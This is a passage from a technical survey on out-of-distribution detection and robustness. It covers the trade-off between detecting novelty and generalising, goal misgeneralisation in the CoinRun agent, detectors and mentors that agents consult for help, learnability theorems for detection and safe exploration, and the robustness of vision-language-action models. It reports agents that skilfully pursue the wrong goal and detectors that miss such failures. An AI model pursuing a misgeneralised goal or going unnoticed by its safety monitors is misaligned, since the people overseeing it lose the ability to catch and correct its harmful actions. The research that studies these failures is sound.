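In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 87.4% of noisy photographs correctly. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, its softmax detector also accepted 42% of foreign ones. Training with the detection loss reduced that share to 6.6%, but accuracy on noisy photographs fell to 72.6%. Testing on clean photographs alone would not have revealed the drop, because accuracy on those stayed at 96%.

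They also varied the weight of the detection loss.

| Weight | Errors on noisy images | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

Most of the improvement in detection came with the smallest weight, and larger weights mainly added errors. Only the trend is informative, because the starting error of 9.6% doesn't match the 12.6% implied by the main results, although the stated settings are the same.

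A second series used a detector based on energy, a score computed from the classifier's raw outputs f₁ to f_K:

E(x) = −log( e^f₁ + … + e^f_K )

Energy is low when at least one output is high, so high energy suggests a foreign image. The smallest weight reduced the share of accepted foreign images from 20.6% to 14.7% with no increase in errors. Reducing the share to 6.1% raised errors to 24.4%. Detection can therefore improve somewhat without increasing errors, even if further improvement does increase them.

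On a larger test with 200 classes of ImageNet, the trade-off almost disappeared. Every existing method that trained on outliers stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the unmodified network's accuracy on noisy images. But the best of them still accepted 51.7% of foreign images, and the unmodified network rejected foreign images equally well when the detector used the network's largest raw output. Li, Lu and colleagues later tested outlier exposure, however, and found a large loss of accuracy.

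Methods designed to improve generalisation can also make a classifier worse at noticing novelty. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) tested three such methods in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. Mixup trains a classifier on blends of images, while IRM and VREx train it to rely on patterns that hold across several training environments. All three raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, from 75.1% to between 76.9% and 79.2%. They also accepted more foreign images than an ordinary classifier in all nine comparisons. For photographs of house numbers, the share accepted rose from 36% to 56% with VREx, 64% with IRM and 97% with Mixup. Better generalisation may not be the cause of this increase, because the methods also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 94.8% to between 90.9% and 93.3%.

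### Managing the trade-off with a margin

Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, learns from unlabelled images collected where the classifier is in use. Some are familiar, some are noisy versions of known classes and some are foreign. An earlier method, WOODS, trains the classifier to give as many of these images as possible an energy above zero, which marks them as foreign, while keeping the labelled training images below zero. This also pushes the noisy images towards the foreign side, and the classifier loses its ability to label them.

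SCONE requires the energy of training images to be below a negative number η, which leaves a margin between them and the boundary at zero. Noisy images have features similar to those of the training images, so their energy falls too.

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy images | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| −2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
| −20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

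A designer can use η to choose between the two abilities, up to about −10, after which detection gets worse with no gain in accuracy. With that margin, SCONE did better on both measures than the ordinary classifier, which was 75.1% accurate and accepted 35.6% of foreign images when scoring them by energy. The unlabelled images gave SCONE information that the ordinary classifier lacked, but this advantage depends on the images being suitable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the training outliers came from a different source than the foreign test images, SCONE labelled 78.8% of noisy photographs correctly, compared with 87.4% for the unmodified network.

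Bai and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, the classifier labels every noisy image correctly if

η < −log 2 − ½Lδ

where each noisy image lies within a distance δ of a training image of the same class in feature space, and L limits how quickly the difference between the two outputs can change with distance. If L = 2 and δ = 1, η must be below about −1.69. The proof sets the two outputs to equal and opposite numbers, z and −z. The energy is then −log(e^z + e^−z), which never rises above −log 2, or about −0.69. Since the detector flags only energies above zero, in this simplified setting it would accept every foreign image too. The proof therefore supports the claim about generalisation but not the claim about detection.

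### Separating doubt from the prediction

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Their classifier outputs a positive number for each class. Each class's share of the total is its predicted probability, and a larger total means a firmer prediction. Outputs of 90 and 10 give the same probabilities as 9 and 1, but the smaller total means more doubt about them. Training increases this doubt on outlier images and penalises changes to the probabilities.

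On CIFAR-10, the method labelled 88.0% of noisy photographs correctly and accepted 5.9% of foreign images, both better than the unmodified network. This is consistent with the invariance argument, because the method gives the detector a quantity that the prediction doesn't use. The method still needs outliers for training, and the classifier is as confident about foreign images as before. A coffee robot with a similarly confident policy would push past the vase unless another part of the system acted on the detector's alarm.

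*Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (2024) analyses both abilities by treating images as points in a graph. It weights each image by how likely random transformations of the labelled and unlabelled data are to produce it. The training loss penalises pairs of images with overlapping features, and the penalty is larger for pairs with larger weights. In this analysis, whether the two abilities conflict should depend on which images the transformations connect. A noisy cat image can stay close to clean cat images and far from an unfamiliar class if the transformations link it only to the cats.

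### Better classifiers also detect unknown classes better

Other evidence suggests that the two abilities improve together. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that how well a classifier detects images from unknown classes is highly correlated with its accuracy on known classes. The relationship held for different training losses and network designs, and on ImageNet as well as smaller benchmarks. They also used a simple detector that flags an image when the classifier's largest raw output is low. Improving the classifier's accuracy on known classes raised this detector's performance to the best then available on several benchmarks.

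This doesn't contradict the trade-off, because the accuracy is measured on familiar data. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers all labelled between 94% and 97% of clean photographs correctly, but their accuracy on noisy ones ranged from 72.6% to 88.1%. A classifier can therefore be very accurate on familiar images and still have lost much of its ability to generalise. For an agent, the closest equivalent of accuracy on known classes is its return in training. There is little reason to expect a high return to make novelty easier to detect, because an agent can earn the full reward while ignoring everything that didn't affect the reward in training.

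### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, regardless of its architecture or training. A causal model describes how changing one thing affects others. An agent that has learned one could supply the predictions that a transition-based detector needs.

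The theorem covers agents that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes, and most current agents can adapt to far fewer. The agent's model may also leave out things that played no part in the changes the agent can handle. For example, a coffee robot that copes with any lighting, layout or motor strength may still have learned nothing about vases.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result, but also shows that an agent that optimises only the immediate outcome of each action can be optimal without learning the transition probabilities. The paper suggests that different capabilities require different amounts of causal knowledge, so success at a task doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned a model a detector could use.

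The theorem also implies that an agent that has not learned how some part of its task affects the reward can't be robust to changes in that part. The video game CoinRun provides an example.

### The moved coin

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) used PPO to train an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When tested with the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

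PPO also trains a critic to estimate future reward. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues also built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The policy had learned to move right, and the agent passed through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic had learned to give its highest estimates just before the wall.

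Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result and then made the coin invisible. The agent's reward barely changed, which suggests that it mostly collected coins by running into them on its way to the end.

A little variety in training was enough to correct the goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in only 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect them throughout the level. This worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in ever larger regions around the upper right corner, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

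In CoinRun, generalising can require a network to keep information as well as discard it. The network can discard information about backgrounds to ignore their differences, but it has to represent the coin to find it in a new position. Varying the coin's position therefore improves generalisation by training the network to keep information that a detector would also need.

### When the CoinRun agent asks for help

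Trinh, Danesh and colleagues tested whether a detector could compensate for the wrong goal in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on the usual levels and an expert on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and the expert chose the action whenever a detector triggered a request for help. They compared methods by how often the agent reached the coin when it received help on a given share of steps.

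Five triggers used the agent's action probabilities or the raw outputs from which they are calculated. One used the largest raw output, which Vaze and colleagues had used with classifiers. Each threshold was a percentile of the trigger's scores in training. In the new levels, a threshold at the pth percentile led to requests on very nearly p% of steps, so the overall distribution of scores had hardly changed. A good novelty score should have triggered many more requests than in training.

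The agent performed better with each of the five triggers than without help, with no significant difference between the triggers. But it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it first met the coin in the middle of a level.

Trinh and colleagues next used Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map ordinary inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. With raw images, it barely outperformed the action-based triggers, possibly because the coin fills so few pixels. It did clearly better with features from the agent's penultimate layer, but the requests it triggered with those features did not correlate with a coin appearing in the middle of the level.

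An agent that asked the expert for help with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than all five action-based triggers and about as well as Deep SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert can take over before the agent passes the coin. Deep SVDD on the agent's features also spread its requests over the level, which may explain its advantage better than any ability to recognise the coin. If the detectors had been compared only with an agent playing unaided, they would all have looked useful.

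### What the agent's features leave out

To find out how much better a request strategy could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the levels with moved coins. At each step, these policies chose between the agent's action and the expert's. One received the raw image, and the other only the agent's features. A developer couldn't train either before deployment, because that would require access to the new levels, but the policies show what each kind of input makes possible.

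| Policy's input | Requests with the coin present | Requests with no coin present |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies did far better than every detector and than asking for help at random. The policy given raw images consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy given the agent's features asked mainly near ledges, where the coin often was, but its requests did not appear to depend on the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, the invariance argument applies, and no detector that uses only those features can recognise a moved coin.

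The evidence for this is strong but indirect. Langosco and colleagues found that the wall in the image influenced the critic's estimate at the end of a level at least as much as the coin did. The network may still contain some information about the coin. A more direct test would be to train a small network to predict the coin's position from the agent's features.

The policy with raw images had the same information as Deep SVDD, but it learned from experience in the new levels that the coin mattered. Detection can therefore fail because the features omit the change, or because the detector has no basis for treating that change as more important than a new background. Features don't always omit the change. For example, the last layer of Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent reflected the changes to its game.

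### Evidence from other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid worlds, Procgen games and simulated robot tasks. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench, the agent can hand control to an expert and take it back. The agent never works with the expert in training, so a developer has no direct way to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues instead simulated the test by training a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and using the original agent as its expert. This requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and they excluded several environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak copy.

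None of the 23 methods was the best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with the probability chosen in the simulated test, outperformed more sophisticated methods in several environments. Triggers based on the agent's outputs did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the earlier CoinRun experiment. YRC-Bench also includes CoinRun, but there the test levels differ in difficulty.

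Danesh and colleagues again trained request policies under test conditions, to measure how well such policies could do. In 15 environments, policies that received raw observations outperformed those that received only the agent's features or action probabilities. The pattern on CoinRun is therefore fairly common among agents trained only to perform a task on their own. The experiments didn't compare policies that differed in how well they generalised, so they don't show that a better policy would have had less informative features.

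Benjamin Plaut, a co-author of both studies of asking for help, has since reported that a simple timer outperformed sophisticated detectors on CoinRun and a maze game. With the timer, the agent asks for help if it has worked on a level for a while without solving it. He gave no figures, and the follow-up paper was not yet public. The timer presumably works because the expert can still go back for a coin that the agent has passed. A timer would not protect the vase, because a robot that breaks it can still make coffee on time.

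### Whether a misdirected agent must also be incompetent

Failing to notice an unfamiliar situation would matter less if an agent that lost its intended goal also lost its skills. The forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* conjectures that an agent trained with a suitable loss won't act intelligently when it is too far from its training to pursue the intended goal. The post draws on the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a part of a network that never does anything in training can't be intelligent.

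The CoinRun agent is a counterexample to the conjecture, since it jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies on its way to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal measure of competence in a small grid world. The measure compares how well a path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits an arbitrary policy. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that became random after an unfamiliar start.

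Christiano's own argument is narrower, and these examples don't refute it. He allows that a harmful failure could use parts of the network that were active in training, "just under different conditions that cause it to behave badly". The CoinRun agent, for example, had practised running and jumping throughout training. One commenter in the forum discussion agrees that the same mechanisms operate in training and afterwards, but denies that the agent must therefore pursue the same goal.

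An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, even though its observations included the penalties.

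Another contributor to the forum discussion proposes shutting an agent down when an autoencoder can't compress its current observation accurately. A factory robot would then stop if it opened an emergency exit and saw bright daylight. One reply is that the autoencoder might also generalise. It could compress the image of a new machine on the factory floor well enough for the scene to pass as familiar, even though the robot had never learned how to behave around it. Such a detector is most likely to respond to large changes in appearance, such as daylight or an upside-down view, which may also disrupt the agent's skills. A moved coin or a vase on the counter changes only a small part of the image and leaves those skills intact.

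## What can be proved about detecting novelty and acting well

The detectors that missed the moved coin may just have been poor. Experiments can't rule that out, because they test only a few detectors on a few changes. A proof can cover every possible detector or every possible change, but it holds only under its assumptions, and most existing proofs concern much simpler learners than a neural network that controls a robot.

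### Why no detector works for every distribution

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner trained only on labelled examples of familiar data. At test time, an unknown share α of the inputs is foreign, and the learner has to flag those and label the rest. Detection is learnable over a set of distributions if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any classifier available to it could reach. The gap between the two must also shrink at a rate that holds for every distribution in the set.

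Overlap between familiar and foreign data makes this impossible. Suppose a camera produces three types of image. Familiar images are 80% type A and 20% type B, while foreign images are half type B and half type C. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar data, and one that rejects everything makes none on foreign data. No detector can do both, because it must either accept type B and miss half of the foreign images or reject type B and flag a fifth of the familiar ones. Rejecting type B is better when α, the fraction of images that are foreign, is above 2/7. The training data contain no information about α, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

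Fang and colleagues express the obstacle as a condition that must hold for every α if detection is to be learnable:

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar data + α × lowest error on foreign data

In the example, the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is 0.1 when half of the inputs are foreign, so the condition fails. Since overlapping distributions always exist, no algorithm can learn detection for all distributions unless its class contains only one detector. A similar theorem holds for the AUROC, so the problem isn't just the choice of threshold.

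Detection can still be impossible to learn when familiar and foreign data don't overlap. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is two, because an interval can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary learning is possible, but not detection, because familiar and foreign data can interleave in ways that no classifier in the class can separate.

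A large enough fully connected network can learn to detect out-of-distribution data that does not overlap with the in-distribution data if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that a training set of realistic size would be enough.

A more useful result applies when every foreign input is at least a fixed distance τ from every familiar one. If the inputs also lie in a bounded region and the familiar classes are learnable, Fang and colleagues report that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds given enough data, because almost every familiar input then has a training example close by and no foreign input does. The theory remains open for foreign inputs that resemble familiar ones, since the two may overlap. In the coffee robot's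 images, repainted walls would probably leave a much wider gap than a small vase, so the guarantee suits the walls better, even though the vase matters more.

### Rejecting inputs that could change the answer

Fang and colleagues' learner must identify foreign data even when it would label them correctly. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) instead let the learner accept foreign inputs, as long as it makes few mistakes on what it accepts. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled examples from an arbitrary test distribution Q. It outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. Both the share of test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong and the share of inputs from P that it rejects should be small.

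Suppose a robot is learning which water temperatures make good coffee, and that the good temperatures form an unbroken range. In training, water at 88, 91 and 94 °C made good coffee, and water at 80 and 99 °C made bad coffee. The robot can avoid all mistakes by declining to classify temperatures between 80 and 88 °C and between 94 and 99 °C. It can safely classify water at 30 °C as bad, even though 30 °C is far from every training example, because every range that fits the data excludes it.

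If all the training batches were bad, the good range could lie in any gap between the tested temperatures. Rejecting every gap would mean rejecting nearly everything, so the robot can reject only the gaps that contain more than k test inputs and predict "bad" elsewhere. The good range fits inside a single gap, so this produces at most k mistakes. The robot needs the unlabelled test inputs to know which gaps to reject.

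Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this reasoning to any class of finite VC dimension:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs that remain.
3. If the search finds one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

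The proof assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the class. That rule agrees with h on every training example, because h makes no errors there. If h were wrong on many of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would be the kind of classifier the algorithm searches for in step 2, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same source as the training data.

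With n training examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension d, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm rejects at most a share ε* of inputs from P, and at most 2ε* of test inputs are accepted mistakes, where

ε* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For the temperature range, d is 2. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the limits are 13% for rejections and 26% for mistakes. With a million examples, they fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. If the distribution did not change, the error would shrink roughly in proportion to d/n instead of √(d/n), but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes when it does change.

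The algorithm may reject any number of test inputs, even all of them if the test data have nothing in common with the training data. In a handwriting experiment, the training set contained only lower-case letters and the test set also contained capitals. A version of the algorithm that needs no labels was highly accurate on the inputs it accepted, and most of the inputs it rejected were capitals.

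The guarantee also assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same. A weakened motor violates this assumption, because the same camera image then requires a stronger command. If even the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

### Certifying a whole test set

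In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) use a learner that accepts or rejects the test data as a whole. It must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability: if it accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the test distribution, and if the test inputs come from the training distribution, it accepts.

One method requires only that every rule in the class divide the inputs with a flat boundary through the origin. In two dimensions, suppose the training data determine the angle of this line to within one degree. The rules that fit the training data can then differ only in two thin wedges, which contain about 1.1% of the training data if those are spread evenly in all directions. The tester counts the test inputs in the wedges and rejects the test data if the share is too high, such as 30%. If the wedges contain only 1% of the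 test data, the classifier can be wrong on at most 1%, wherever the other test inputs lie.

This method fails when the boundary can lie far from the origin, because almost all the training data may then have the same label and give little information about where the boundary is. Klivans and colleagues combine the method with a comparison of moments, which are averages of products of the input's coordinates, such as variances and correlations. If enough moments match, any two low-degree polynomials that were close on average in training are also close on the test data, because their squared difference is another polynomial. Polynomials that closely approximate the true rule from above and below can therefore remain accurate on the new distribution.

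Certification can be much harder than learning. Consider convex sets, where a point is positive if it lies inside an unknown region with no dents or holes. In d dimensions, the known learning algorithms take very roughly 2^√d steps, while any certifying algorithm needs at least 2^(cd) steps, for some constant c > 0. Ignoring constants, that means about a thousand steps for learning and 10³⁰ for certifying when d is 100. Older methods bound the error by measuring the distance between the training and test distributions, but a follow-up paper, *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), notes that these methods give no guarantee for learners with realistic running times unless the test distribution satisfies strong assumptions.

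Both Rejectron and the tester define novelty by its effect on the learner. They look for test inputs on which rules that fit the training data disagree. This is close to the view that a situation is outside when training leaves the right action undetermined. They can therefore accept data that look nothing like the training set. They also avoid the conflict in Zhang and colleagues' theorem on detection and generalisation, because the learner can reject an input without making its classifier less confident. However, the tester may reject a harmless change, because acceptance is required only when the training and test distributions match.

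Neither method applies directly to an agent, because both need a sample of test inputs to determine what to accept. If the coffee robot stops whenever a tester rejects, it visits different states from those in the sample. A developer could collect a sample by running the robot, but some failures would then occur before the test.

### Saying "I don't know" a limited number of times

An agent usually has to decide about each situation as it arrives. In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh proposed in 2008, the learner must either give an accurate prediction or answer "I don't know". When it answers "I don't know", it then observes the outcome. It may answer "I don't know" only a bounded number of times, whatever order the inputs come in.

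Suppose a robot knows that water at 80 °C makes bad coffee, that water at 88 °C makes good coffee, and that the lowest good temperature is a whole number. That temperature could be anything from 81 to 88 °C, which gives eight possible rules. When asked about a temperature, the robot makes a prediction if all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", tastes the coffee and discards the rules that were wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so there can be at most seven. The robot reaches seven if it is asked about 87, 86 and so on down to 81 °C, and the coffee is good every time.

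This limit makes KWIK learning useful for exploration. If the learner predicts the outcome of each action, the agent can follow those predictions where it has them. When the learner outputs "I don't know", the agent can treat the action as worth trying, since the trial either reveals something good or removes some uncertainty. The number of such trials can't exceed the limit on "I don't know" outputs.

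The limit depends on how fine the distinctions are. If the lowest good temperature can be any tenth of a degree, 80 rules fit and the learner may need 79 trials. If it can be any real number, there is no limit, because the next question can always fall in the remaining gap. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn in such settings. Their learner avoids this because it sees the test inputs together and may make a few mistakes.

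### Avoiding permanent mistakes with a mentor

Exploration of this kind also assumes that trying an unfamiliar action does little harm. That is true for an agent that might spoil a batch of coffee, but not for a surgical robot that might make a fatal incision. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents that can ask a mentor instead. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do. Each action y has a payoff μ(x, y), which is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe on that step. The product of the payoffs is the probability of finishing the run without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues want the gap between this probability and the mentor's to shrink to zero as T grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks also falls to zero.

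They assume local generalisation. Let π(x) be the mentor's action for input x. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

An action that the mentor recommended in a similar situation is thus almost as safe as the one they would recommend now. The agent generalises by transferring earlier answers to similar situations, and a situation is unfamiliar if no earlier answer is close enough to transfer.

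Even with this assumption, the aim is impossible if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose the inputs are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in each section is independent of the others. With L = 1, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has to guess in the at least 9,000 sections where it asked none. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, which leaves it roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is never at risk.

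The positive result therefore restricts the mentor's policy to a known class. Either the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in any region, or the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity for learning step by step. The algorithm assigns a weight to each policy in an approximation of the class. On most steps, it draws a policy according to these weights and proposes that policy's action. On a few randomly chosen steps, it queries the mentor and reduces the weights of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every stored input for which the mentor recommended the proposed action.

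The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. For a run of T steps with n-dimensional inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes grows like T^(1/(2n+1)) while the risk from each shrinks like T^(−2/(2n+1)). With one dimension and 1,000 steps, there are 10 mistakes with a 1% risk each, or 10% in total. With a million steps, there are 100 mistakes with a 0.01% risk each, or 1% in total. The risk doesn't fall during a run. An agent facing a longer run has to use a stricter distance threshold from the start.

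The rates become very slow as the number of dimensions rises. The table shows how long a run must be before each bound falls to 10%, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions of the input | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ steps | 10⁶ steps |
| 2 | 10⁵ steps | 10¹⁰ steps |
| 10 | 10²¹ steps | 10⁴² steps |

These are upper limits, so an agent might do much better in practice, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

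### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot that never moves breaks nothing, but it also does nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also earn reward, in decision processes where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the environment. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, an agent can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it can't use what it learns.

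With a mentor and local generalisation, their agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks a question again falls to zero. They describe this as the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. Earlier results for finite environments could rely on the agent eventually asking about every state.

The proof starts with a standard algorithm that learns from the correct answer at every step, and changes it to learn only from answers on randomly chosen steps. Adding the distance check produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. The proof then shows that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns high reward. This is possible because the agent never observes its payoffs, so one run satisfies the guarantee for every payoff function that obeys local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues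 choose payoff functions that represent transition probabilities, which lets them limit the reward lost both by reaching worse states than the mentor would and by choosing worse actions.

The imitation algorithm DAgger asks its expert only after the learner has acted, which is too late if a mistake is permanent. The mentored agent instead asks before it acts in an unfamiliar state. The new construction also reduces how often the agent asks. With ten dimensions, the bound on the share of steps where it asks falls to 10% after about 10²² steps instead of 10⁴², which is still far more than any real run would take.

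### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with a safe option to abstain. For each input, the agent either abstains for a reward of zero or commits to an existing policy that works well in familiar conditions. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes the reward of committing, with some noise, only when it commits.

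The theory represents fully familiar conditions by a single point, where committing has a positive reward, and measures novelty by distance from that point. It also assumes that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. If L = 2, committing at a distance of 0.1 can't lose more than 0.2, but committing at a distance of 100 could lose nearly 200.

Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary. Many learning algorithms begin by trying every action once, whatever the input. But if very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, committing on the first step can have an infinite expected loss.

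Caution doesn't always work. Suppose an agent will receive 1,000 inputs, all at a distance of 1,000, and L = 1. Committing might earn 1 point each time or lose 999, and the agent has no evidence about which. If it commits even once, it could lose 999 points, but if it never commits, it could miss out on 1,000. No strategy does well in both cases, because the agent learns nothing by abstaining.

The algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar point, and it enlarges that region when the agent has more steps ahead to recover a loss. It also abstains where past results show that committing would cause a loss. For example, with L = 2 and no noise, a loss of 1 at one input implies a loss at every input less than 0.5 away. For inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible choices tends to zero as the number of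 steps grows. As with the mentored agents, the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The setting is also simpler than most tasks for agents, because committing doesn't affect which input comes next. And it requires abstention to be safe, which depends on when the agent abstains. Haider and colleagues found that stopping their robot arm failed to prevent most drops of a moving box.

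### How far the assumptions hold for deep agents

The guarantees that depend on a known class are of little use for large neural networks. If a network's VC dimension were one million, Goldwasser and colleagues' formula would give an ε* of about 10.8 with a million examples, which guarantees nothing because ε* is a share and can't exceed 1. Reducing ε* to 0.1 would take about 20 billion training examples and as many test inputs. Klivans and colleagues' results mostly require training inputs from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, which camera images don't follow.

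Computation is another obstacle. The running time of Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm grows with the number of policies it uses to approximate the policy class. For a VC dimension of 10 and an accuracy of 0.01, their upper bound on that number is about 10³⁶.

The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, because the guarantees compare the agent with the mentor rather than with the best possible policy. But this means they allow the agent to break vases if its mentor carelessly breaks them. The mentor must answer before the agent acts, and Liaw and Plaut doubt that every system can have a human supervisor as the number of deployed systems grows.

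Local generalisation needs a distance that is small only between situations where the same action is safe. Plaut and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that the distance can use any encoding of the situation. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable encoding would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or the encoding, only how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one that it asked about. They consider finding this distance easier than constructing a full encoding, though still far from trivial.

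That distance is in effect the score of an out-of-distribution detector, so the theorems assume a good detector rather than show how to build one. If the coffee robot measured distance with features that left out the vase, as the CoinRun agent's features apparently left out the coin, the distance between otherwise identical kitchens with and without a vase would be zero. Local generalisation would then require the mentor's action in the kitchen without the vase to be just as safe beside the vase. If it isn't, the guarantee no longer applies, but the algorithm still treats the kitchen as familiar, and the robot may push past the vase without asking the mentor.

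## Unfamiliar situations for agents built on large pretrained models

Most of the agents described so far learned their tasks from scratch. Many newer agents start from a backbone, a model already trained on a vast collection of images and text, which a developer then tunes on a much smaller set of tasks. Such an agent has at least two training distributions, and the company that made the backbone often doesn't disclose the first.

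A situation can resemble an agent's pretraining data but not its tuning data. If the coffee robot has a pretrained backbone, the backbone has probably processed many photographs of vases, even if the robot's tuning data contain none. Its features may therefore represent the vase, whereas the CoinRun agent's features apparently left out the coin. But the policy would still have no experience of acting near a vase. A detector that compared the scene with the pretraining data would rate it as ordinary, although a comparison with the tuning data could flag it. In practice, developers usually have access only to the tuning data.

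### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs these movements as tokens, the discrete codes that language models use for pieces of text. Other VLAs, such as π0 and π0.5, start from random noise and refine it into a smooth movement. These models typically plan a short sequence of actions called a chunk, carry out the first part and then plan again.

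Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes these tasks in seven ways. The table gives the success rates of OpenVLA and of OpenVLA-OFT, a version tuned with a different method.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
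| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% |
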